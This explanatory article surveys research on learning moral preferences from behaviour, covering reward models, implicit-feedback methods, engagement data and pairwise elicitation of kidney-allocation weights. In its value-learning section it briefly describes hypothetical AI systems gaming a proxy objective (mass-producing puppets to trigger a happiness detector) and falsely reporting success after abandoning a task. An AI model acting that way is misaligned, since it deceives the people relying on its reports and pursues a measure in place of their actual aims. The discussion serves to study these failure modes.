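# Learning moral preferences from behaviour, and judging in context under uncertainty

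## What it means to learn moral preferences from behaviour

Learning moral preferences from behaviour is a research problem in artificial intelligence. The aim is to build a system that uses what people do, choose and say over time to work out what they believe is right, and that still acts sensibly when the evidence is limited or contradictory.

Suppose an assistant has helped run a family's home for eight months. One evening the fifteen-year-old daughter tells it that she has skipped school on the last three Thursday afternoons because she cannot face one of the classes, and asks it not to tell anyone. The next morning her mother asks the assistant whether the girl is all right.

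The assistant has a long record of the family's behaviour. The mother opens every message from the school within minutes. She once asked for her daughter's search history and then closed it unread. The father has told the assistant to stop reading out messages from the girl's friends. Twice, the daughter confided something and then told her parents herself within the week. From this record, the assistant could learn how much each parent minds not knowing and what the daughter tends to do with a secret. It would still have to judge whether the daughter's request binds it, and whether three missed afternoons are serious enough to override a promise.

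Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, analysed a similar case. A smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police. They wrote down norms for the family, the manufacturer and the law, attached to each norm the values it serves, and worked out which arguments could be accepted together. This left two consistent positions, one for calling the police and one against. Choosing between them required a ranking of the values, and their example ranked legality first and health last. With that ranking, the house calls the police under one rule for comparing sets of values, while the two positions tie under another. They assumed the ranking, but eight months of watching a family might supply one.

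The list of options matters too. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) considers the same house and adds the option of speaking to the teenager herself. The family's assistant could similarly urge the daughter to tell her mother.

### Preference, moral preference, moral judgement and considered value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone ranks X above Y. Many preferences have nothing to do with morality. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) mention a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes, and they doubt that the example has any particular ethical force. A moral preference is a person's ranking of actions or outcomes by what they hold to be morally better, as shown in their choices or judgements.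 A moral judgement is a verdict that a particular act was right, wrong or permissible. A considered value is one that a person still endorses after relevant information and reflection.

The mother can hold all four at once, even if they conflict. She has a preference for reading her daughter's messages when she is worried late at night, and sometimes she does. Her moral preference is to leave them alone, which she thinks is morally better, and she told her sister so when the sister went through a nephew's phone. On the day she finds out about the Thursdays, she makes the angry moral judgement that the assistant did wrong to keep quiet. Some weeks later, after hearing why her daughter avoided the class and thinking about whom else the girl would have told, she believes that a child needs someone to confide in, but that secrets should not be kept once there is danger. This view is a considered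 value if she still holds it after learning more and thinking further.

An assistant that logs which screens she opens will pick up the late-night reading and may conclude that she approves of surveillance, while one that learns from her verdicts will pick up the anger. This matters in practice because most AI systems in wide use are built on the assumption that matching people's preferences also means matching their values, as Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Li explains that the assumption can fail because people act under constraint, trade one value off against another, or have preferences that rest on bad information. Someone's idealised preference, which is what she would want if she were informed and rational, may differ from anything in the record.

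### Reward functions and reward models

To act on what it has learned, a system usually represents it as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. For the morning question, such a rule might score telling the mother everything at 2, a cheerful denial at −6, and urging the daughter to speak first at 5. The numbers show which option is better and by how much, so the system can weigh a small gain in one respect against a large loss in another, but they don't record the reasons.

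Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that uses these numbers most directly. A system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually settles on a policy, a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Whoever sets the rewards therefore largely determines how the system behaves. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, researchers tried to produce ethical behaviour by changing the reward function in 22 studies and the policy in eight.

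A designer can write the reward function by hand or estimate it from human data. An estimated reward function is called a reward model, and it is used to train or steer a system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the task into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to score well on it. The split is convenient, but it means the agent pursues the estimate, including any errors in it. For example, if the reward model has learned that the mother likes calm mornings, it may give the cheerful denial a fairly high score.

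### Why researchers turned to learning values

For decades AI research had little need to learn values, because people supplied the objective and the machine found the actions that best achieved it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In the 1980s the field stopped assuming that a system knows the state of the world for certain, but it mostly kept assuming that the system knows the objective, and Russell finds it hard to see why. Even a medical recommendation involves the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors and insurers, which nobody fully knows at the start.

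The trouble with a hand-written objective is what it omits. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and gestures, then build an intelligent machine that maximises recognised happiness. A sufficiently capable machine would do best by mass-producing cheap puppets that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares quotes Russell on the general problem. If an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe an outcome, the optimum will often push the other variables to extremes, and some of those may be things people care about.

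The same thing could happen in the family's home if the assistant's objective were to minimise the hours during which a parent is unaware of a problem. That objective leaves out the daughter's trust, so the assistant would score best by listening at every door and reporting everything. Banning it from listening at doors would not help much, because it would look for the nearest permitted substitute.

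Soares suggests, by analogy with vision, that a system might learn from labelled examples which outcomes are valuable. Nobody can write down a formal test for a cat in a video, yet people can train a system to recognise cats. He also warns that the system could learn the wrong thing. In an old parable of machine learning, a classifier seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods, but it had learned to detect brightness, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one. A family's record can mislead in the same way. If every secret the assistant has kept so far concerned a birthday present, the data fit a household that respects confidences and one that enjoys surprises equally well.

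In another of Soares's examples, an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system abandons the friend, spends the savings on the operator, and reports that all is well. Because she trusts the report, she may be happier than she would be with an honest rescue. Her reactions would then reward the betrayal, although she would reject it if she knew the facts. Soares also warns that a system can understand what people intend without pursuing it. Armstrong (2015) adds in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because a system already has some values while it learns others, and these can affect its willingness to learn.

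Russell condensed his answer into three principles. In slides by Russell (2017), the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell replaced "values" with "preferences" and called behaviour the "ultimate source". "Preferences" covers far more than "values", including many things a person would disown on reflection.

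The uncertainty in the middle principle matters when a system can learn more about its objective. A system that can never learn more may as well average over the possible objectives and act on the average, but Russell points out that this shortcut is no longer valid once further evidence could arrive. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the mother would want to hear what her daughter confided, in which case telling her is worth 10, and a 40% chance that she would not, in which case it is worth −10. Silence is worth 0. On average, telling her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so a system that averages will tell her. The assistant could instead first ask her, in general terms, whether she wants to hear about private conversations. The question may arouse suspicion, which subtracts 1 from the plan's value. If she answers truthfully, the assistant tells her only when she wants to know, and the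 plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. A system that took its objective as certain would not ask, because her answer could not change its objective.

All this is a strong case against complete hand-written objectives but a weaker one for learned objectives, since in Soares's examples learning fails in much the same way, through whatever the data leave out. Written rules are also still used where the stakes are highest. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a ChatGPT user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, his company OpenAI will try to contact the user's parents and, if it can't reach them, will contact the authorities if harm is imminent. He conceded that the principles behind this rule conflict and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI resolves the conflict.

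A public rule has the advantage that outsiders can test it. For Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but the testers had linked some of theirs for longer, so the reply explains only part of the failure. A rule works only if the system can detect when it applies. This rule also doesn't cover three missed Thursdays, and it is hard to imagine a list of rules that would cover every such case in every family.

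Where no rule applies, the assistant will still favour some values over others. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, built 8,707 household scenes in which the possible actions serve different values, and had ten AI models of the kind used to plan for robots choose among them. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to pass over privacy. When prompted to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, they chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. They sometimes failed to identify which action served the value, and sometimes had difficulty departing from their default. Language models wrote the scenes and the residents' reactions, so the study cannot show what real families would want. It does suggest that an assistant may come with a ranking of values that nobody in the house chose, and that instructing it to follow a different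 ranking may not be enough to change its choices.

### Uncertainty about facts, about preferences and about what is right

The assistant's doubts that morning are of different kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some doubts are about facts, such as whether the daughter is avoiding a dull teacher or someone who is hurting her. Liao and colleagues separate such questions from questions about norms, and treat whether the teenager's marijuana is medicinal as a matter for observation. Better evidence can in principle settle these doubts.

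It can also be unclear what a person prefers. The mother closed the search history unread, perhaps out of respect or perhaps because the phone rang. Observing more of her behaviour or asking her directly may help. But a person may have no settled preference. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

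The remaining doubt is about what is right. Even if the assistant knew exactly why the girl skips the class, and knew that both parents would want to be told and that she would not want them told, however long any of them thought about it, it could still be unsure whether a fifteen-year-old has a claim to confidentiality from her parents. Watching the family for more months would not answer that question. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and have proposed ways to act under it.

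Moral uncertainty seems to remain even for someone who thinks that morality just is the satisfaction of informed preferences, because the members of the family disagree, and a view about whose preferences count, and for how much, is itself a moral view. Russell, whose first principle comes close to this position, lists among the open problems how to decide for several people and what to do about the preferences of evil individuals.

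In practice, factual and moral doubts arise together. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes alerts to parents whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, and *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be building something similar. Staff at Meta review each flagged chat, and if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, the company alerts the parent and accepts some false alarms. The teenager's intent is a question of fact, but the decision to alert anyway depends on a moral judgement about how much worse a missed warning is than a needless one, which might damage a teenager's trust. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, alerting makes sense whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Better detection would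 improve the estimate of danger, but it could not determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### The order of the work

To build a system that could handle the morning question, designers work through several steps, roughly in this order. They choose which behaviour to record, then fit a model to it. For single choices, the model can be a set of weights on the things that matter. For long runs of actions, they usually use inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function that would best explain the actions. They then try to separate what people value from their mistakes and prejudices, and to capture how context changes a verdict, since missing a class matters more in exam term than in June. Over months, they have to tell a change of mind from noise, and keep the assistant from causing the changes it records. Next, they combine the views of people who disagree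 and choose an action, which may be to ask or to wait. Finally, they ask the family whether they endorse the result on reflection. Early errors are hard to repair. If the record includes only the nights when the mother read the messages, and none of the nights when she decided against it, the later steps rely on a description of her that she may not recognise.

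## Choosing which behaviour to record

The family's assistant could record almost anything the parents do with it, including which messages they open, how long they look at them, what they say in reply, and which of its drafts they rewrite. These records would conflict. For instance, the mother's late-night reading suggests a different preference from the view she states. Before fitting any model, a designer has to decide which records to treat as evidence of what the mother thinks is right.

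### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How much there is | What else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to posed dilemmas | A verdict on a described case | As much as the designer pays for | The wording, a wish to look good, details the person imagined |
| Costly actions | What someone gives up for the sake of something else | Little | Ability to pay, fear of discovery, lack of alternatives |
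| Ratings | Overall approval of a response | Little | Tone, length, agreement with the user |
| Clicks and viewing time | What holds attention | A great deal | Curiosity, outrage, compulsion, position on the screen |
| Edits | The gap between a draft and what the person would send | Some, wherever the system writes drafts | Style, factual corrections, the expected reader |
| Follow-up messages | Whether a reply fell short, and often how | A great deal | An unclear first request, an attempt to get round a rule |
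| Mouse and eye movements | Where attention goes, moment by moment | Continuous, if the person allows it | Length of the text, layout, the need to scroll |

The more thought a behaviour takes, the less of it there tends to be to record. Posed dilemmas are useful because the designer can change one detail at a time, asking the mother about three missed afternoons and then about ten. Her answers have no consequences for her, though, and she may answer as the parent she would like to be. That is only partly a defect, because those answers may reflect her considered values better than her behaviour does when she is reading messages at midnight.

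Actions that require a sacrifice can show how much a person values something. If a father gives up an evening's paid work to fetch his daughter from a party that has turned nasty, he shows that her safety matters more to him than the money. But a father who would lose his job by leaving a night shift may care just as much and stay at work. A model that ignores the difference in what each father would lose will infer that the second cares less.

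Edits are informative because they show both the rejected version and the chosen one. If the mother edits a letter to the school and deletes a line blaming the teacher, she may think the line unfair or only unwise. The assistant learns less from a draft she sends unchanged, because she may have been in a hurry.

People seldom give ratings, though these seem the obvious behaviour to record. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1–3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs-up, and earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied. Ratings can also teach a system to flatter its users.

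Chang and colleagues looked for a signal of preference that could be collected without asking people for it. They had 59 crowd workers question language models about topics from Wikipedia, while a website logged the mouse and used the webcam to estimate where each worker was looking, about ten times a second. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked, but factors unrelated to liking also affected their behaviour. They read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and the mouse followed the eyes closely only on longer answers, where they had to scroll. The study tested preferences between explanations of encyclopedia topics, not moral judgements, and someone who spends a long time on an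 assistant's advice to lie may admire it or be appalled by it.

People also reveal their preferences in what they write for one another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn existing posts and articles into questions that a reader might ask, then scored new answers against the original text. This produced training data without annotators, and the resulting models did better on tests of general helpfulness, though those tests did not cover moral judgement either.

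### Turning conversations into training data

A follow-up message is often more useful than a click because the user explains what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A system that learns from corrections therefore has far more data than one that relies on praise.

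In their first method, user-guided rewrites, a language model uses the feedback in a user's message to rewrite the answer that the user was unhappy with. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite marked as preferred. The researchers also have a model summarise the user's past conversations into a short description, which they call a persona, and attach it to the pair. They discard pairs of low overall quality and pairs in which a reward model scores the rewrite below the original. They then train on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a reward model during training.

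Many requests get no follow-up, so Jin and colleagues use a second method for these, called user-based rewards. The language model generates 64 candidate answers, and a reward model scores each one given the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form a pair for the same kind of training.

Both methods improved the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated judge compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 54.9% with rewrites and to 52.5% with user-based rewards, when the trained models were also given a persona. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama model about three-quarters of the time. The researchers tested personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not moral judgement. In the reasoning tests, simulated users pointed out errors in mathematics.

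Discarding pairs raised the rewrites' improvement in overall win rate from 2.5 points to 23.4. Jin and colleagues explain that raw conversations include feedback that is harmful, inconsistent or out of line with common expectations. Filtering out such feedback makes sense for a complaint about formatting, but it is riskier with moral feedback, because a reward model trained on common expectations could discard a sincere minority view along with the noise.

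Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewriting and the reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The same model goes back over its answer, word by word, and computes how likely each word would have been if it had known the user's reply in advance.
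3. The method compares this likelihood with the original one.
4. Training makes words that have become less likely rarer in future, and words that have become more likely commoner.

For the word *y* at position *i*, after a conversation *x* and with the user's reply *o*, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = log [ P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier words) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier words) ].

Suppose the assistant opens a draft apology with "Hey", and the daughter asks for something more serious. If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.05 when shown her reply, the signal for that word is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and the model becomes less likely to open that way. If she changes the subject instead, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing, as it should.

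The researchers trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 and the larger Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.9. But Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but did slightly worse on the hard prompts.

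Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person. One of these users liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and after 50 exchanges the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match. These preferences were about writing style, so the experiments don't show that the method can learn what someone thinks is right.

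Using it for that purpose also has a risk, because under idealised assumptions the method amounts to maximising the hidden reward function of whoever is talking. In the family's home, that is often the daughter. If she complains whenever the assistant suggests telling an adult, the assistant may stop suggesting it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone cannot distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

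### Silence is not disapproval

Users react to only some answers, which can make their reactions misleading. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems, using copying an answer as its example of implicit feedback. First, the data contain no definite negatives, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. Second, there is selection bias, because some answers draw more feedback than others regardless of quality. For example, people often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy friendly conversation.

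Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

*copy* = *liked* × *acts*.

Each term is 0 or 1. *Acts* is 1 if the user would copy a good answer of this kind. A copy therefore means that both terms are 1. Silence has three possible explanations: she liked the answer but wasn't going to copy anything, she disliked it and would have copied a better one, or she disliked it and wasn't going to copy anything.

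If *a* is the estimated chance that she liked an answer and *t* is the estimated chance that she copies an answer she likes, then the chance that she liked an answer she did not copy is *a*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *at*). If *a* = 0.6, not copying lowers the chance that she liked the answer from 60% to 13% for a factual answer with *t* = 0.9, but only to 57% for a friendly remark with *t* = 0.1. A model that treated not copying as dislike in both cases would wrongly learn that people dislike friendly remarks.

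During training, a language model converts each request and its answer into a list of numbers. Two small networks then estimate *a* and *t* from that list. ImplicitRM uses these estimates to divide each silent example among the three explanations. The friendly remark, for example, counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked. ImplicitRM updates both networks as if these shares were labels, recalculates the shares, and repeats.

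On a safety dataset, the resulting reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated silence as dislike and 75% for the best competing method. Removing either correction lowered that figure by more than ten points. After Wang and colleagues used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.93 on one benchmark for refusing harmful requests, compared with 0.84 after training with the model that treated silence as dislike.

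This method's tests came closest to morality of any in this section, since refusing to help with harm is at least partly a moral matter. But no user expressed a moral view by copying anything. Wang and colleagues simulated the implicit feedback by hiding some of the labels in explicitly labelled datasets. They also assume that copying an answer always means approval, but someone may copy an answer to show friends how bad it is.

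A deeper problem is identifiability. The logs record only how often people copy an answer, which is the chance that they like it multiplied by the chance that they copy it if they do. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of people like the answer and half of those copy it, or that 30% like it and all of those copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the estimated shares are already correct, so we can't use it to determine which is true. The straightforward remedy is to ask a random sample of silent users whether they liked the answer. The family's assistant needs to ask too, because if neither parent objects when it keeps a secret, they may approve or they may not know there was one.

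### When engagement and stated preference come apart

Clicks and viewing time can also mislead because people may act against their own wishes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away.

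In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the second self's preferences count as the real ones. Each item on the platform is worth *v* on average to the forward-looking self, and the time it takes up is worth *W*. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self can keep her there, with probability *p* after each item. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session and her expected benefit from it are

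length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* = 1.4, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0. The session lasts five items and the user's benefit is 2. A platform can lengthen the session to six items by offering content that stays worthwhile for longer, which raises *q* to about 0.83 and the benefit to 2.4. It can also do so by making the content harder to put down, which raises *p* to 0.5 but lowers the benefit to 1. The platform sees six items either way. If it keeps raising *p*, its figures improve for a long time, but once *p* passes two-thirds, the benefit turns negative and the user stops visiting.

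Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's operators want only to benefit its users, so the failure comes from misreading the data rather than from greed. The assumption that the forward-looking self is always right is harder to accept in moral cases. A father who believes in strict discipline may comfort his daughter on impulse, and that impulse may be a better guide than his belief.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted which posts each user would engage with. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order, including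 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, the participants wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

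Milli and colleagues then ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers caution that the pool was small and that the algorithm had picked about half of it, so civil tweets from opponents may have been rare. Even so, the result is evidence against treating stated preferences as considered values, because people can sincerely ask for more of what flatters their own group.

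### How much of the data is moral

Most requests to an assistant have little to do with right and wrong. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users by expertise, level of detail, tone and structure, and found, for instance, that 84.5% preferred a serious tone. Knowing that would not help an assistant decide a moral question, such as whether to keep a fifteen-year-old's secret.

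If one follow-up in 200 raised a moral objection (a made-up rate), the 50,000 exchanges in Kleine Buening and colleagues' study would contain 250 objections, spread across subjects as different as lying and the treatment of animals. Even a rate several times higher would leave few examples on any one subject. A model could therefore score better on a general test without learning anything about morality.

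Even messages that concern morality can be poor evidence of a moral preference. When the daughter asks the assistant not to tell anyone, she shows what she wants, but she may still believe she ought to tell her mother. The question Milli and colleagues asked has the same limit, because someone may think she should see reports of a famine even though she doesn't want to.

A few events in the family's record probably provide most of the evidence about their moral preferences, such as when the mother closed the search history without reading it and when the daughter later told her parents the secrets herself. Eight months of music requests add little.

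### Criteria for choosing a signal

A useful test is whether the person would have acted differently if they had held a different moral view. The mother opens messages from the school within minutes, but most parents would do the same, whatever they think about a teenager's privacy. Closing the search history is better evidence, because a mother who saw nothing wrong with reading it would probably have read it.

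The record should also include the times when someone could have acted and didn't, such as the nights when the mother left the messages alone. For each one, it should include what the person knew and what else they could have done.

Designers should also check whose behaviour is missing. In Milli and colleagues' study, 53% of the participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount of data from ten. At home, the daughter may talk to the assistant every day and her father once a week, but that is no reason to give her views seven times the weight of his.

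No single signal meets all these requirements, so it makes sense to combine a plentiful one with a few direct questions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little extra data can help a platform work out what kind of content it is offering. The assistant could occasionally ask the mother whether she would want it to treat something specific she did as a guide. If her answers often contradict predictions made from the logs, the logs are measuring something other than her moral preferences.

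Getting consent can take more than a signature on a form. The mother can agree to let the assistant record her own behaviour, but her agreement doesn't cover her daughter or the friends who send messages to her daughter's phone. People also need to know what the system will infer, since someone who agrees to have her mouse movements logged may not expect the system to draw conclusions about her conscience. Moral evidence is often the most private kind, so a designer should collect as little of it as the task allows, let people see and delete it, and ask them a question instead of using a sensor where either would do.

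A model may perform about as well without an intrusive signal. When Chang and colleagues removed the gaze data, prediction accuracy fell only from 64% to 63%, and the language models they trained without it gave better answers. They collected their data with consent and did not record video, but they warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without asking.

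## Estimating moral weights from pairs of choices

The simplest complete way to learn someone's moral preferences is to pose dilemmas. A designer shows the person many pairs of options, asks which option in each pair is morally better, and uses the answers to estimate how much weight the person gives to each detail of the options.

Researchers have tried out much of this method on organ transplants, particularly kidneys. Donated organs are scarce, and algorithms already help decide who gets them first. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people on American waiting lists for solid organs at over 100,000. The question also suits the method because a few numbers can describe each patient. Most members of the public have nothing to gain from either choice, so their answers probably reflect what they think is right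 more than what they want for themselves.

### The logistic choice rule

The designer describes each patient by a list of features, which are numbers such as how many children the patient has, and gives each feature a weight. Patient A's score is the weighted sum

*s*(A) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

Here *n* is the number of features, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are A's values on them, and each *w* is the amount that one more unit of that feature adds to the score. The logistic choice rule assumes that the better A scores against a rival B, the likelier the person is to choose A, following an S-shaped curve:

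P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), with *d* = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

P(A) is the chance that the person chooses A over B, *d* is A's score minus B's, and exp(*x*) is the constant 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model and often write it as P(A) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)), where *p*(A) = exp(*s*(A)).

In an invented example, a person's weights are 0.4 per dependent child, −0.3 per daily alcoholic drink and 0.05 per year of life the transplant would add.

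| | Children | Drinks a day | Life-years gained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Patient B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |

The scores tie, so *d* = 0 and the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.5. If B would gain only 15 years, B's score drops to 0.75, *d* is 0.25, and the chance of choosing A rises to about 0.56.

In practice the designer sees the choices and has to infer the weights from them. This is easy when two patients differ in only one way. If the person chooses the patient with one extra child in 60 out of 100 pairs, the weight that predicts this is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. But most pairs differ in several ways, so a computer starts from a guess at the weights and corrects it.

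Suppose the guess is the set of weights above, B would gain 15 years, and the person chooses B. The model gave A a 0.56 chance of being chosen, so its error is 0.56. The computer multiplies this error by A's value minus B's on each feature (2 children, 1 drink and −5 years) and by a small step size, say 0.01, then subtracts the results from the weights. The weight on children falls from 0.40 to 0.39, the weight on drinks moves from −0.30 to −0.31, and the weight on life-years rises from 0.05 to 0.08. With these weights, the chance of A is 0.52. The computer repeats this for all the recorded choices, many times over, until the weights settle at the values that make the whole set of choices most probable. If the person always picks the patient with more children, a larger weight on children always makes the choices more probable, so the weight would keep growing. Designers usually add a penalty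 for very large weights to prevent this.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions someone's choices must meet for this model to be exactly right. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. Each feature must count separately from the others, and each extra unit of a feature must count the same. The chances must also fit together across pairs. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 for each pair. Multiplying them gives 49 to 9, so the person should pick A over C about 84% of the time, which a designer can check.

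### What the weights mean

The ratios between weights are exchange rates. In the example, a child counts for as much as eight added years of life (0.4/0.05), and avoiding one daily drink counts for as much as six years.

The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses. If we multiply all three weights by ten, the exchange rates stay the same, but the 0.56 chance of choosing A becomes 0.92. Someone who applies a rule without much thought may therefore have larger weights than someone who cares a great deal but finds the cases hard, so a larger weight on children doesn't by itself show that a person cares more about them.

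Weights also omit people's reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about kidney allocation. Some counted drinking against a patient because it might harm the new kidney, while others thought that patients who had ignored a warning should answer for it. Both attitudes could produce a weight of −0.3, but they lead to different judgments about a patient who has given up drinking for good. A distaste for drinkers, which the person might disown on reflection, could also produce that weight. A designer therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether it represents a considered value or a prejudice.

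A weight can also reflect a preference about a feature that the designer left out. Many of the people interviewed used age as a proxy for how many years a patient would gain. If the pairs show life-years but not age, a wish to favour the young could inflate the weight on life-years.

### Putting elicited weights into a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others, and the remaining patient doesn't get a kidney. An algorithm that only counts transplants ranks the two swaps equally.

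Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and other health problems. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably made people more likely to name it. Having dependants came fourth, far behind, and the researchers left it out.

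They then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, producing 8,092 choices. The young, healthy, light drinker was chosen in 94% of their comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6% of theirs.

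Freedman and colleagues pooled the answers and fitted the Bradley-Terry model. For their simulations, they gave each of the eight patients a separate score, *p*, instead of adding up weights for the three attributes. They set the favourite's score to 1, and the runner-up, who differed only in having had skin cancer, scored 0.24. These scores mean that someone choosing between the two would pick the favourite about 81% of the time. The researchers point out that they do not mean saving the favourite is four times as important.

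Nobody in the survey had compared saving one patient with saving two, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that achieve it. The decision to put the number of transplants first was the researchers' own moral judgement and was not learned from the participants.

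They ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of patients overall, with or without the scores. Each kind of patient had roughly that chance without the scores, but using them made the algorithm match the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with type O. Everyone else had a good chance of being matched either way.

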